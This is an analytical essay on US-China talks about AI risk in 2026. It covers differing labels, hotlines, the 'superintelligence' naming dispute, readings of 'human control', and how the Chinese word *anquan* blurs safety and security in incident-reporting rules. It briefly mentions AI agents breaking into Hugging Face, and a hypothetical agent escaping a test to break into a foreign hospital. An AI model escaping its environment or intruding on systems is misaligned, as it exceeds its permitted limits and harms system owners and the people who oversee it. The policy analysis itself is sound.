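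The second round never took place. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the trouble at Geneva to who attended, and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. When Beijing suspended other talks in these years, it cited American actions, such as Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and the 2024 arms sales. Vocabulary may still have caused trouble in private, and could be one reason the two sides issued no joint statement after Geneva.

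### Did a friendlier label open the talks?

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a new label for the relationship they would build. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit called it "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the Chinese version had gained a third principle, respect, which Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) listed first. The White House used only the original two in the title of its September fact sheet, promising "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China".

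Xinhua reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi then explained what China means by the three words. Respect covers territorial integrity and "core interests", which for Beijing include Taiwan. Reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other. Fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", which is hard to reconcile with American policy on AI. According to *Bessent*, Frudd's 2026 report for The Epoch Times, Scott Bessent was asked in November how the United States could work with China and still win the race, and he replied "We must stay ahead". So the United States probably did not accept Wang's definition of fairness when it agreed to the term.

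Beijing connects the label with the talks. At the summit that produced the formula, the leaders also agreed to hold an AI dialogue, and a Fudan University commentary (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as a natural part of building the new relationship, according to *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao.

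But the first exchange on AI came four months after the new label and took place within the trade consultations, according to Chinese state radio. The trade truce had already given both governments a reason to keep talking, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July added an urgent topic. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition "remains unchanged". The label was probably more a result of better relations than a cause, though it may have made the talks easier for Chinese officials to defend at home.

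### Seat belts and speeding

Beijing also distrusted the American word *guardrails*, which covers hotlines, notification rules and other arrangements to stop a quarrel from becoming a war. American ships and surveillance planes regularly operate near China's coast. Beijing wants these missions to stop, but if a hotline makes them less dangerous, Washington may send more. Commentators often sum up this objection by comparing a hotline to a seat belt that encourages the driver to speed. Qin said in March 2023 that if the United States did not brake, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing".

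The objection can be correct even if the hotline works. Suppose the United States flies 10 missions a year and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a crisis, for an expected one crisis a year. A hotline that halves the risk of each flight would cut this to one every two years. But if the Americans felt safe enough to fly 30 missions, the expected number would rise to 1.5 a year. The hotline would increase the expected number of crises only if it led Washington to more than double its flights, and there is no good evidence that it would.

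American officials reply that the missions are legal and will continue anyway, so both militaries need a way to handle an accident. They also think contact matters most when relations are worst. David Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks on AI with Tsinghua University, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that such dialogue happens in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

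The two views came into conflict on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. That day the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman later said that by using force the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The two countries' defence chiefs did not hold substantive talks again until April 2024.

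China refused to answer the phone line because the United States had just shot down the Chinese balloon, not because of any dispute over the line's name. This fits Xiao Qian's observation that China tends to want trust before cooperation, although refusing contact is also a way to show anger. Washington had done something similar the day before the shootdown, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon.

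The Chinese objection has not prevented agreement on AI. In September 2026 Beijing accepted the incident channel, and the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". One likely reason is that an AI accident could start in either country, whereas Chinese planes don't patrol off California. Xiao thinks mutual trust on AI is unrealistic for now, and recommends crisis channels and exchanges about accidents without waiting for it. Wang Yi has even adopted the driving metaphor. He says countries should embrace AI but fit the brakes before setting off, according to Li Yan (2026), who directs technology and cybersecurity research at a Chinese state think tank.

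The balloon incident is still a bad sign for the AI channel. The channel would be most useful just after an intrusion that looked hostile, but that is also when Beijing might think the atmosphere was wrong for a call.

### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments announced the September results separately, as they had stated their positions separately in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972.

| | Washington | Beijing |
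|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November | A "dialogue" in November |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

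Trump had argued for the new name at the United Nations on 22 September, calling it more accurate and saying he hoped other countries would adopt it, Zaobao reported. He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. After meeting Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the change. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint.

The Chinese foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the Americans' choice of term, but it proposed more discussion "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). That proposal suggests the two governments had not yet agreed, and the ministry kept saying "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. The White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term was therefore at least exaggerated.

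The difference has done no obvious harm, because American officials use "SI" for the whole technology, including the chatbots that everyone else calls AI. If they meant the term literally, there would be no "SI incidents" to report through a shared channel, since no AI far beyond human ability exists yet. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

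A less conspicuous difference may matter more. Washington promised that the next "exchange" would occur by November, and an hour's conversation between the leaders could count as one. The Chinese text published by the state broadcaster CCTV instead uses *duihua*, the word for "dialogue" in the name of the new talks, and Xinhua's English version calls it the next "round". The Shenzhen meeting fits those terms much less well, so the two governments may have missed their first deadline under the Chinese wording.

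The two governments also disagree about how the dialogue relates to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo, asked whether the narrow format was closer to American thinking, said that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but was willing to talk to Washington as well. Each government could therefore join the talks without giving up its position.

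### Human control of what?

The two accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. Bessent described a rule about military decisions. Xi called for keeping AI always under human control, according to the Chinese account quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. His call covers all AI but sets no rule for any particular use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would be a failure of human control in Xi's sense, but Bessent's rule would not apply to them because the break-in was not a military action.

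Xi had also used almost the same words two months earlier, when he said at the White House welcoming ceremony that AI should always remain under human control. The Shenzhen sentence may therefore be a standard Chinese formula rather than something new the two men agreed on.

Trump gave a third version. According to Frudd, he told reporters on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what these were. If he meant Bessent's military rule, he and Bessent were describing the same agreement. If he meant the "moderate regulations for safety purposes" he had mentioned to Fox News, there may be a second, unwritten understanding. The three men gave different accounts of what the agreement forbids.

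### What does *anquan* mean?

English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish *safety*, which concerns accidents and unintended system behavior, from *security*, which concerns deliberate attacks. The ordinary Chinese word for both is *anquan*, which appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security.

Xiao's work shows how the distinction between safety and security can disappear in translation. Before the September summit, she wrote in an English article published by CISS, her research centre at Tsinghua, that the two countries were beginning to agree on "the importance of AI safety and security". The centre's Chinese translation refers to the importance of *rengong zhineng anquan*, or AI *anquan*, using *anquan* for both safety and security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal a change of priorities,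 a Chinese newspaper could use the same name before and after.

A meeting on "AI safety" can therefore have a wider agenda in Chinese than in English. An American delegation might come to discuss how to test models and control agents. Its Chinese counterparts could reasonably add stolen data, cyberattacks and content that the party considers a threat to its rule, as well as chip supplies, because dependence on a hostile supplier is a national *anquan* problem. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to leave out export controls, which is harder to justify when the subject is *anquan*.

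When China complained at Geneva about American restrictions, the Americans may have thought it was changing the subject. But the wording probably had little to do with the complaint, since Chinese officials also complain about chip controls in trade meetings. An ambiguous title for talks can also help, because each side can accept the agenda and raise its own concerns.

Specialists can remove the ambiguity when they need to. China's 2024 AI safety framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in how people use it. Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to a June 2026 CISS collection.

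### When a word becomes an obligation

Vague wording has helped the two governments before. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided near Hainan in 2001, China held the spy plane's 24 crew members and demanded an apology. Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the spy plane's landing without permission. Chinese media translated this with a phrase that readers could take as an apology, American officials denied that it was one, and the crew went home after 11 days. Neither side had to do anything further, so their disagreement about the letter's meaning didn't matter.

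The incident channel works in much the same way for now. The published terms don't oblige either government to use it, so each can decide what counts as an incident. That would change if they agreed to a rule such as "each side shall notify the other within 24 hours of any serious AI safety incident", with *anquan* in the Chinese text.

The two governments' starting points already differ. Stan reported that, in the talks before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national-security threats. Li Yan proposes notification of *anquan* incidents, and his examples of AI's *anquan* risks include models that escape their test environments, cyberattacks and floods of false information.

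| Event | "Safety incident" in English | *Anquan* incident | National-security threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a hospital abroad | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A faulty model shuts down one city's traffic lights | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A thief copies the weights of an American model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot spreads false rumours that start a run on a Chinese bank | Doubtful | Yes, on Li's list | Not for Washington |

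The theft would cause the most trouble. The United States could keep quiet about it under the English text, but the Chinese text would require it to tell Beijing within a day that someone had stolen one of its most valuable models, even if it suspected that the thief worked for China. If Washington said nothing and Beijing found out, Beijing could accuse it of breaking the agreement, and each government would be right according to its own text. The wider word would also require China to report the run on the bank to a government that it might suspect of starting the rumours.

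Negotiators could avoid the problem by listing events instead of using one general word. "An AI agent gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other country" means much the same in both languages, and covers the trigger that Paul Triolo expects. They would still have to decide whether to include theft. A better translation won't settle that, because the United States has good reasons to keep a theft secret and China has good reasons to want to know about it.
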